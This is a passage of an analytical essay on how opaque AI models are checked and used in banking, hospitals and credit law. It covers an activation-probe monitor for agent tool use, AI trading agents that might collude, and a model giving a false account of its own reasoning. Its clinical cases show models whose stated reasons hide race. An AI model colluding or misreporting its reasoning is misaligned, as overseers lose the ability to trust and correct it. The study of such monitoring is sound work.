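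Time is another constraint. In Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?*, the consultant Christian Debes says that when a model gives a confident wrong answer, most teams log it, perhaps add it to a test set and move on, because the model is right 98% of the time and tracing one error can take a long time. This is one practitioner's impression, but it suggests that better tools for looking inside models would help only firms that also set aside time to use them.

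### The Barclays monitor

Some bank staff have tried to use interpretability for this kind of checking. Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024), in *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models with applications to the financial services*, studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, distributed its attention when asked to spot possible violations of fair-lending law. Tatsat and Shater, who both work in quantitative analytics at Barclays, made a general case in *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) for applying mechanistic interpretability to finance. In a second paper with the same title (2026), they built and tested a monitor for agents.

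Suppose a client asks an agent about Tesla's income statement. The agent can look up the figures with a tool or answer from what the model learned in training, which may be out of date. If it skips the lookup, the answer may still look normal. The agent can also do harm by using a tool, for example by sending an instruction that nobody can withdraw. The monitor reads the model's activations just before each step and estimates whether the step requires a tool and whether the next tool action carries low, medium or high risk.

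The researchers used two models with public weights, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They recorded activations at six layers of the first and four layers of the second, averaged them over the last 32 tokens before the step, and fed them to sparse autoencoders that others had already trained. This gave a long list of feature strengths, z. A probe then calculated the probability that the step needed a tool as

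p = σ(w·z + b)

where w holds one weight for each feature, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A similar probe divided the probability among the three levels of risk. The examples came from a public Nvidia dataset of recorded agent steps, not from a bank. The researchers assigned the risk levels by keyword. Looking something up counted as low risk, writing a file as medium, and changing a password, sending an email or running a system command as high.

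The GPT-OSS probe correctly predicted whether a tool was needed in 75.3% of 1,993 steps held out from its training. Always answering "yes" would have scored 51.5%. The probe missed 267 of the 1,027 steps that needed a tool and wrongly flagged 225 of the 966 that did not. Tatsat and Shater also replayed 760 recorded tasks with GPT-OSS itself. The model failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures. This is the most useful result for a bank, because a log of an agent's actions doesn't show that a required action is missing.

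The risk probe's score for GPT-OSS is higher, at 90.3%, but less informative, because 876 of the 987 tool actions in the test were low-risk. A monitor that always answered "low" would have scored 88.8% without detecting a single risky action. The probe recognised 49 of the 69 high-risk actions and rated 17 of the remaining 20 as low-risk. A bank that blocked only the actions flagged as high-risk would have let all 20 through.

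When the researchers skipped the sparse autoencoder and trained simpler probes directly on the activations, accuracy with GPT-OSS rose to 81.8% for tool need and 94.0% for risk, on a slightly different set of steps. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this but argue that the autoencoder lets an auditor see which features set off a warning, whereas the simpler probes give only a score.

The features they list make this defence only partly convincing. The features that count most towards "tool needed" in GPT-OSS have labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", from which an auditor can learn little about why the agent needed a tool. In Gemma, the leading risk features all concern passwords, logins and account security, but the keyword list had defined password and login tools as high-risk, so the probe may have learned to recognise a topic rather than a danger. When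 the researchers tried the GPT-OSS probe on a trading task from another benchmark, it rated all five steps as high-risk, including two that only looked up order details and account information. Across that benchmark, the risk probes agreed with the expected level less than half the time for both models, though the researchers had to map its tools onto their own risk levels. The tool-need probes agreed more often, in 87.7% of cases for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma.

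Tatsat and Shater also tested whether the top features mattered by setting them to zero and running the probe again. Removing ten features reversed four of ten probe decisions for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 reversed only one of ten for Gemma. Because they changed the probe's input and not the model's own computation, the test shows what the probe depends on but not what makes the agent act. They leave experiments on the model itself to later work.

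Most banks could not apply the method to the models they rent either, because the monitor needs activations, which suppliers of closed models do not normally provide. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63% of the financial firms it surveyed had built internal processes on outside foundation models. OpenAI supplied 76% of firms, Google 57% and Anthropic 35%. A bank could switch to an open-weight model and monitor it in-house, or ask its supplier to run the monitor and report the results, though it would then again have to trust what the supplier told it.

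### Many firms, few models

Reliance on the same few suppliers also creates a risk that no bank can manage alone. In the British surveys, the three most-named model suppliers accounted for 18% of all those named in 2022 and 44% in 2024. In 2026, the top three accounted for 54% of reported relationships with model suppliers. Concentration is clearly rising, although these figures count relationships rather than how much work each model does.

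Suppose 20 funds each use a model that misreads the news on one day in a hundred and, when it does, sells £100 million of shares. On average the funds together wrongly sell £20 million a day, whether they use 20 different models or all use the same one. If the models fail independently, five or more funds will sell on the same day about once in 730,000 days. If the funds share one model and it fails for all of them at once, they will sell £2 billion about every hundred days. Each fund's failure rate is the same in both cases, so its own validators would not notice the difference.

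In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents responding alike to the same prompts "could amplify volatility in stress", especially if their objectives drift from the original ones, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. The Bank is studying such herding with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, and they are considering "circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or halt trading across a market. Breeden also said that investors still use AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, so her warning is a forecast.

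Other officials share the concern but disagree about the remedy. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November and examined how agents at different institutions might respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, warned that trading agents could also collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). He compared this to the problem any client faces when an agent has its own interests, and he did not call for new rules. Breeden had been more open to them. She said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human is unlikely to be able to approve everything they do (Cyprus Mail, *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets*, 2026).

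In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, listed dependence on a few suppliers and increased market correlation among the main risks of AI. In June 2026 it called for tighter safeguards on AI agents, according to the commentary *Agents of Change, Indeed*.

Not all of this risk comes from opacity. If many funds followed a published rule to sell whenever prices fell by 5%, they could cause a crash together even though everyone understood the rule. Regulators can also look for herding without opening any model, by giving many firms' agents the same simulated crisis and comparing their trades. However, this reveals common behaviour only in the situations they simulate, and a shared flaw might appear in one that nobody thought of. Understanding how the models work internally could help find such flaws. This is more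 worthwhile when hundreds of firms use the same model, because they can all benefit from the discovery of a single flaw. But only the supplier, or someone it gives access to, can do this work. Using several suppliers protects a firm if one of them has an outage but, as with models that vote, it helps less against errors that the models share.

### Power, water and industrial control

Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as the pumps in a waterworks or the switches in a power grid. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators to learn how AI can fail, consider whether a plant needs it for the task, set up governance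 and testing, and keep people in charge of safety. They also advise operators to ask suppliers whether their equipment contains AI, and not to let language models make safety decisions.

The advice, like the British nuclear guidelines, is to keep safety separate from the software that runs the process. A relief valve on a pipe, for example, opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the software is doing. An operator who keeps that separation can use a model to schedule maintenance or forecast demand without understanding its mechanism, and loses mainly efficiency when the model is wrong. Because the model is opaque, the operator forgoes whatever it would have gained by giving the model more control.

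The separation is less complete where a model advises people. Suppose hundreds of alarms are going off in a control room and a language model ranks them in the order staff should deal with them. A person still makes the decision, but has no time to check the model's reasoning. A wrong ranking can delay the right response, and a relief valve guards against only some of the consequences. Debes expects many systems to be impossible to audit in ten years, because models are growing more complex faster than people are learning to explain them. He sees the danger to critical infrastructure as the result of choices made by the engineers who document systems, the managers who buy them and the regulators who decide what to allow.

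### Is opacity what keeps AI out?

Financial firms rated 12% of their foundation-model uses as highly material five months before Amodei published his claim, so it was too strong if he meant that firms kept opaque models out of important work altogether. But he wrote only of "many applications", and the 2026 survey supports him if he meant those in which a model acts alone, since very few firms let agents trade or make payments. It is harder to tell whether opacity is the reason.

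When the regulators asked firms in 2024 what limited their use of AI, a lack of explainability ranked near the top, alongside other problems.

| Constraint on using AI | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of talent and skills | 25% | 32% | 24% |
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23% | 29% | 10% |
| Safety, security and robustness | 19% | 32% | 30% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% |

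Explainability was a large or medium constraint for 54% of firms, compared with 51% for safety. But of the four constraints, explainability was the one firms were least likely to call large. The answers cover every kind of AI, and most of that AI was not generative in 2024. In 2026, firms again named limited transparency among the prominent constraints, along with information security and operational resilience.

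Some of the remaining barriers, such as cost and poor data, would exist even if every model were fully understood. In a PwC survey of more than 1,000 executives at US financial firms, 77% said that most of their AI investments produced no measurable return, and 41% named poor or fragmented data as the biggest obstacle to wider use, according to Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms face AI workforce gap as job cuts loom* (2026).

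Liability also gives managers good reason to want a person to approve an AI agent's payments, however well anyone understands the model. British regulators said in October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the firm that uses it, as Legal 500 reports. The FCA also holds senior managers personally accountable for AI systems, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Interpretability could help a manager take reasonable steps to understand the risks, as the FCA expects, but she would still have to answer for a mistaken payment.

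Unreliability probably explains a good deal too. The GPT-OSS agent in the Barclays tests skipped a third of the tool calls it should have made. A bank can discover this by counting the skipped calls, and it would be right to keep such an agent away from payments even if it could explain every error perfectly. Opacity becomes the main obstacle only after a model has passed its tests, when the remaining errors are too rare to measure but still too expensive to risk. Few financial uses had clearly reached that stage by 2026.

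Firms were also cautious about autonomy before the boom in language models. In 2024, when foundation models made up only 17% of AI uses, firms had already limited full autonomy to 2% of all uses. They withheld it from decision trees and simple statistical models as well, including some that a validator could explain. Amodei's mortgage example is a separate matter because it depends on what the law accepts as an explanation.

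The surveys suggest that opacity did not stop firms from buying outside models for their most important systems, but left most of them understanding those models less well than their own. Firms could reduce part of this problem without interpretability through ongoing monitoring and periodic review, which require only a model's inputs and outputs. Lewis Silkin notes that both were much less common than checks before release. Monitoring would not, however, give a validator the evidence about design that she expects for a credit model. She must get that from the supplier, which cannot yet explain the model in detail either.

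## Do doctors need to know how a medical model works?

Hospitals have the same problem as banks, since the suppliers of language models cannot tell them in detail how a model reaches its answers. So far doctors use AI most often for paperwork. The American Medical Association reported in February 2025 that 66% of the US doctors it surveyed had used some kind of AI in their work in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. About a fifth used it for notes, charts and billing codes, and 12% for help with diagnosis. Many hospitals got language models through software they already had. Epic, a major supplier of electronic health records, built GPT-4 into its product in 2023, as Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) note in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. Paperwork matters to patients too, because a doctor who reads a model's summary instead of the full record doesn't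 see what the model left out.

Medical-device regulators ask makers for much less than an explanation of how a model works. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, makers should tell users what a device is for, how they developed it, how well it performs and, where it is available, its logic. Because makers should share the logic only where it is available, the principles allow for devices whose logic nobody knows.

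US law also exempts some advisory software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A language model can easily print reasons next to every recommendation, but those reasons may not describe how it reached them. Claude, for example, explained its answer to 36 + 59 with a method it had not used. A doctor who reads an explanation like that has not reviewed the basis for the recommendation.

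### The asthma rule

The most cited case in this debate dates from the mid-1990s, when several US institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

Neural networks were the most accurate models. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of patients, the neural network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted risk factors.

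The researchers also tried a method that produced readable if-then rules. It was less accurate, but it learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die. When the researchers asked the project's doctors about this, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that lowered these patients' risk.

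Accuracy scores could not reveal this, because the test patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data. Suppose that 5 in 100 asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 in 100 would die without it. A model that predicts 5% is right about past patients, so it does well on the test. If the hospital then sends these patients home, four times as many die. A larger test set wouldn't help, because the records contain hardly any asthma patients who went without intensive care. The rule of three, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures, wouldn't help either, because using the model changes the outcomes it predicts.

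Because the rules contained the asthma pattern, the researchers inferred that the neural network must have learned it too, though nobody had observed it in the network itself. They knew several ways to repair this fault, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they didn't know what else it had learned. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they too received aggressive treatment. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk but expressed this as a single weight that they could change.

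Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 of these patients to train a more flexible model that people could still read. It calculates a risk score and converts it into a probability of death, p:

score = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here b sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve for one measurement, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a chart for a pair, such as age and cancer. A doctor can look at every curve and see how many points it adds to a patient's score. A patient with a 10% risk of dying has a score of about −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises the risk to at least about 23%.

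Asthma lowered the score in this model as well. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care was again the cause, but had not yet confirmed it. They also found that the data listed every heart rate between 40 and 120 only as "normal". If doctors think a curve is misleading, they can redraw it or set it to zero without retraining the model.

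Being readable did not make the model less accurate. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the best of the less readable methods. But it used only 46 measurements per patient. In a second study, which predicted who would soon return to hospital, the model used 3,956 measurements and had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues examined only the most important terms for three patients, rather than going through the whole model as they had before.

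A language model that reads doctors' notes has no list of terms. The pneumonia case is good evidence that medical records contain dangerous patterns and that people can find some of them in a readable model, but it doesn't provide hospitals with a readable substitute for a model that summarises free text.

### London's comparison with medicines

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that people had drawn the wrong lesson from the case. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. They use these drugs because experience and trials show that the drugs help. Doctors can find their own judgements about individual patients just as hard to explain.

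London also argues that plausible explanations have hurt patients. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although scientists had a theory about how each would work. London therefore trusts measured results more than explanations of how something works. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand means accepting more missed diagnoses. London calls a blanket preference for such models a "lethal prejudice" unless someone can show that it brings patients a larger benefit.

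He also denied that the pneumonia network was wrong. It estimated the risk of dying under the usual care, and asthma patients did well under that care. The mistake would have been to use this estimate to decide who could safely stay at home. If the data had recorded each patient's treatment in detail, even a simple model could have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. London therefore wanted regulators to restrict each model to tasks for which its makers have validated it. The makers should test it on several sets of data, compare it with standard care in trials and keep auditing it afterwards.

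He is right that the two questions differ, and nobody needs to look inside a neural network to see that. In practice, though, the researchers noticed the difference because they could read the rule. They were also preparing the kind of trial London asks for. They rejected the neural network because they feared it would harm patients during the trial, and by reading the rules they could remove one such danger before anyone enrolled.

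The comparison with medicines is also weaker when hospital practice changes. An aspirin tablet stays the same after its trial, but the accuracy of the pneumonia model depended on how hospitals treated people with asthma. Suppose a hospital that sees 20 such patients a year runs short of beds and stops sending them to intensive care. Their death rate rises from 5% to 15%, or from an average of one death a year to three. An audit could easily take years to detect the change, because even at the old rate three or more patients would die in about one year in 13, and at the new rate there is a 40% chance of two deaths or fewer in a year. Anyone who knew that the model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk could have predicted the problem as soon as the policy changed.

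This requires knowing only what the model relies on, not having a complete account of its mechanism. That knowledge also helps when patients differ from those in the trial, which London himself stresses is common in ordinary practice. Doctors have to guess how a drug will affect such patients, just as a model's users have to guess whether its patterns still hold for them.

London's standard would be especially hard for language models to meet. A model that screens for one eye disease has one task, which researchers can test thoroughly. An assistant that answers any question about any patient has too many tasks to validate one by one, so a regulator who followed London would have to forbid most open-ended use. His argument supports the use of opaque models in hospitals only for narrow, well-tested jobs.

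*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and reaches a similar view. It finds the case against autonomous black boxes convincing, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. A radiologist who can see the fracture on the X-ray needs the model's reasons less than a patient whose treatment no doctor will check.

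### Do explanations protect doctors?

Because their models are opaque, many developers add an explanation to each output. According to the trade publication HealthExec, Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues point out that these explanations come from a second, simpler function that imitates the model's outputs, while the original model still makes the decision. If the second function gives the same answer as the model in 95 of 100 cases, then in the other five it explains a decision the model did not make. Even in the 95 cases where the answers match, it may reach them differently.

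*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2021 paper by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, argues that current explanation methods can't justify individual decisions and that developers should concentrate on thorough validation. A common type of explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. If the map colours part of the lung in a patient with pneumonia, a doctor will probably assume that the model detected the cloudy patch there, because that is what the doctor would have looked for. But the map shows only which area influenced the model, and the model may have responded to the edge of the heart in the same area. Orgad and colleagues, who are far more hopeful about interpretability, agree that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant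 features, not which pixels mattered.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the practical question in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with test results and chest X-rays. The participants had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They first judged two cases without AI, and were right 73.0% of the time. Then they saw six cases with a model's predictions. In three of these, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for instance by having it predict pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. A random half of the participants also saw heat maps.

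| Model shown | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the true benefit could be larger, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave more than a third of the original loss. The study used written cases with no real patient at risk, and heat maps are only one kind of explanation. Still, this is better evidence than most of the debate relies on, and it is evidence against relying on clinicians to catch a biased model by reading its explanations.

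*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies to critics that even an approximate explanation can improve a clinician's working knowledge of a model, make the clinician and model more accurate together, and help the clinician justify a decision. The slightly larger gain with the standard model is consistent with that argument. However, doctors most need help when the model is wrong, and the heat maps did little in those cases.

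Trials with language models have mostly tested the advice as a whole. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had only the usual references, so the doctors who used it had good advice available but benefited little from it.

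Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite danger with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI. One group saw a language model's recommendations without errors, and the other saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. Together, the two trials show that a doctor's supervision is an imperfect safeguard, whether the model is right or wrong. But neither trial compared advice with and without reasons, so they can't show whether a better explanation would have led doctors to trust the model at the right times.

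All of these experiments concern a busy clinician looking at one patient. Developers and doctors found the asthma rule by examining a model before anyone used it, when they had time to ask why a pattern was there. Explanations may fail to help the busy clinician and still be useful to people examining a model before its release. Most research on the internals of medical models is aimed at developers and auditors.

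### Race and sex inside clinical models

Ahsan and her colleagues at Northeastern University wanted to know where a language model holds information about a patient's sex and race. They asked OLMo-7B, a small open model, to invent patients with particular diseases. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 98% of the invented patients were women, compared with about 64% of real patients in US studies.

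The researchers then used activation patching, which means copying activations from one prompt into another. They ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model, recorded the activations at "Male" and inserted them while the model processed the name of the disease. When they did this at one middle layer and at least doubled the strength of the activations, every patient the model invented was a man. The activations for "prostate" in "prostate cancer" had the same effect. Information about race was more spread out in the model. Patching a single layer changed the patients' race less reliably, and patching several neighbouring layers at once worked better.

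Ahsan and colleagues next applied the method to hospital notes about women with anxiety. After they removed references to sex, inserting "female" activations instead of "male" ones made the model predict a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often. Inserting "Black" instead of "white" activations made it do so 8.25 points more often, although this difference varied a lot with the wording of the question. When they instead stated the patient's sex or race in the prompt, the differences went in the same direction, at 3.6 and 4.3 points. An auditor with no access to the model's internals would therefore have found both biases.

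In a second study, *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders on two of Google's small Gemma 2 models. They looked for the feature that best predicted whether a hospital note was about a Black or a white patient. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The feature they found was active on "African American" and on some conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It was also active on mentions of cocaine use, imprisonment and gunshot wounds. The sparse autoencoder helped the researchers decide which associations to test, whereas an auditor who tests only outputs has to think of them first.

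Ahsan and Wallace asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent, and strengthened the feature while the models read the notes. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The prompt told the models to state the patient's race first and then explain their answer, but none of the explanations gave race as a reason. In the sample they print, the model cited stress, anxiety and medication, so a doctor could not have told from the explanation that race had changed the answer.

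These large effects come from artificially changing the model's activations, so they don't measure how strongly race influences an ordinary request. Ahsan and Wallace measured that by comparing outputs alone, after writing "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical notes. For Black patients, the average shift was equivalent to raising the odds of predicting uterine fibroids by about two-thirds and cocaine abuse by about a sixth. The larger model was less likely to recommend pain medication for Black patients, while the smaller one was more likely to.

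Knowing the feature did not help much to remove the bias. When the smaller model invented patients who abused cocaine, 88% of them were Black. Telling it to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%. On real notes, however, switching off the features related to race had almost no effect. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of five tests but overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in a long note the model mixes race with clinical details. If so, removing the bias would also remove information that doctors need.

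The study also showed that a feature's label can be badly wrong in a new setting. One feature was publicly labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" because it was active on text about replacing car parts. In hospital notes, it was active on text about replacing heart valves. Anyone auditing a clinical model whose feature labels were made from general text will need to relabel the features first.

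This is academic work that isn't tied to a product, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supported the second study. The researchers found similar associations in the larger GPT-OSS 20B. But two people worked on both studies, and the notes came from one hospital in Boston, so other teams would need to repeat the work elsewhere before hospitals drew general conclusions.

### What an Alzheimer's model relies on

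Interpretability may also teach doctors about a disease. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, including methylation, the chemical tags that help switch genes on and off. The company trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. It then worked with Goodfire, an interpretability company, to find out what the classifier relied on.

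The researchers expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's. Probes showed that Pleiades held information about both methylation and the length of each fragment. To find out which the classifier used, the team trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the diagnosis, and all nine closely followed fragment length, according to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

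This gave them a hypothesis they could test without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of DNA, for 2,478 candidates in total, and kept the 11 that predicted the disease most consistently. A logistic regression on those 11 measures had an AUC of 0.78 in a separate group of patients. Similar models based on methylation or on the cells the DNA came from scored 0.55 and 0.54, little better than guessing. The final version combined all three kinds of measure and reached 0.84. It did not detect Parkinson's disease, so it probably wasn't responding to brain disease in general.

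The separate group had only 25 people. The 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.78 runs from 0.56 to 0.95, and the interval for methylation alone runs from 0.29 to 0.79. These intervals overlap so much that fragment length may not be the better signal. Goodfire acknowledges the small sample and says tests in larger groups are under way. The separate group differed from the first in age, method of diagnosis and possibly how staff collected the samples. These differences make it a harder test than new patients from the same study, but the companies that made the discovery ran the test themselves.

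Both companies stand to gain from a positive result. Goodfire presents Prima Mente as a customer and uses the project to advertise its services. Prima Mente hopes to design drugs as well, according to the trade publication GEN. In March 2026 it won $1 million, as announced in AD Data Initiative's *Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026). That prize was for AI tools that speed up research and does not confirm that the blood test works.

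Goodfire also warns that fragment length might predict the diagnosis because of how the samples were handled rather than because of the disease. If one clinic stored its blood for longer and also saw more Alzheimer's patients, the model could have learned to recognise the clinic. As in the asthma example, the pattern in the data would be real, but the disease would not be its cause. Because researchers know that the classifier relies on fragment length, they know to rule out this explanation first, which they can do by processing blood from patients and healthy people in exactly the same way.

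## What explanation does the law require?

Bank validators and doctors want to understand a model to do their jobs. Someone denied a loan, a job or a public benefit with a model's help wants to know why, and whether they can do anything about it. Some people had a legal right to reasons long before language models existed, but these rights differ in what they require. A law could require the mechanism, or how the system computed its result. It could require only the main factors, such as income or length of employment. Or it could require a contestable reason, specific enough for the person to see what evidence would prove it wrong.

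Amodei writes that in certain applications, the fact that nobody can see inside AI models is "literally a legal blocker" to using them. His example is mortgage assessment, where he says the law requires decisions to be explainable. He doesn't name the law, so testing his claim means looking at the rules for lenders.

### Refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which dates from the 1970s, entitles Americans to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and they can't just tell an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against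 the applicant, so "length of employment" is enough.

The commentary also suggests a way to find the principal reasons when a lender uses a scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. Suppose an applicant needs 100 points and gets 95, made up of 20 for income, 12 for length of employment and 63 for repayment history. Applicants who only just passed got 31, 25 and 46 on average. She fell 13 points short of them on employment and 11 short on income, so the lender gives her those two reasons. A language model that reads the whole application has no points to compare, so its user has to find the main factors in some other way.

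In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders that they had to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions even if an algorithm was too complex to understand. If they could not give those reasons, they could not use the algorithm. Lenders commonly explain a complex model with a simpler one that imitates it. A footnote said they had to be able to check that the imitation was accurate, which the bureau thought might be impossible for some models. A later circular warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one.

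The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. It withdrew 67 documents that day because its new policy was generally not to issue guidance. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the bureau did not question the content of any of them. The withdrawal left the Act and the regulation in place, so a lender that gives inaccurate reasons still breaks the law, and the applicant can still sue. But she can no longer cite current guidance that a model's opacity is no excuse, and would have to argue this from the regulation itself.

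Rejected job applicants have no comparable general right under US federal law. An employer that rejects an applicant because of a background report must give the applicant a copy. In a 2024 circular, the CFPB said that algorithmic scores used in hiring could fall under the same rules, but it withdrew that circular on the same day as the others.

### The Austrian phone contract

European law covers more kinds of decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits computers from making decisions alone if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information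 about the logic involved".

A company cannot easily avoid these rules by buying a score from someone else. Under a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

The leading case on Article 15 began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the company replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, contradicting the assessment that had led the operator to refuse her. The company refused to explain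 further, citing trade secrets.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided the company had already complied. CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the second court thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The company would also have to provide a list of scores covering six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

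The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, interpreted the law differently in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). It held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The court also held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining.

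The GDPR requires an explanation that a person can use to contest a decision. The judges reasoned that CK could not use her right to contest the decision without first understanding why the company had made it. Even a complete account of the mechanism would not be enough unless someone explained it in terms she could follow.

The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation must be faithful. If the company reported a different score to CK from the one behind the refusal, it had to explain the difference. She may still be unable to check the explanation herself. When a company claims that the explanation contains trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see. But Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied requests for an explanation when trade secrets were at stake.

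### The AI Act's new right

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply if a loan officer genuinely makes the decision with a model's help. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* fills part of this gap. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include decisions about public benefits and, as Euronews (2025) reported, analysing CVs and assessing loan applications.

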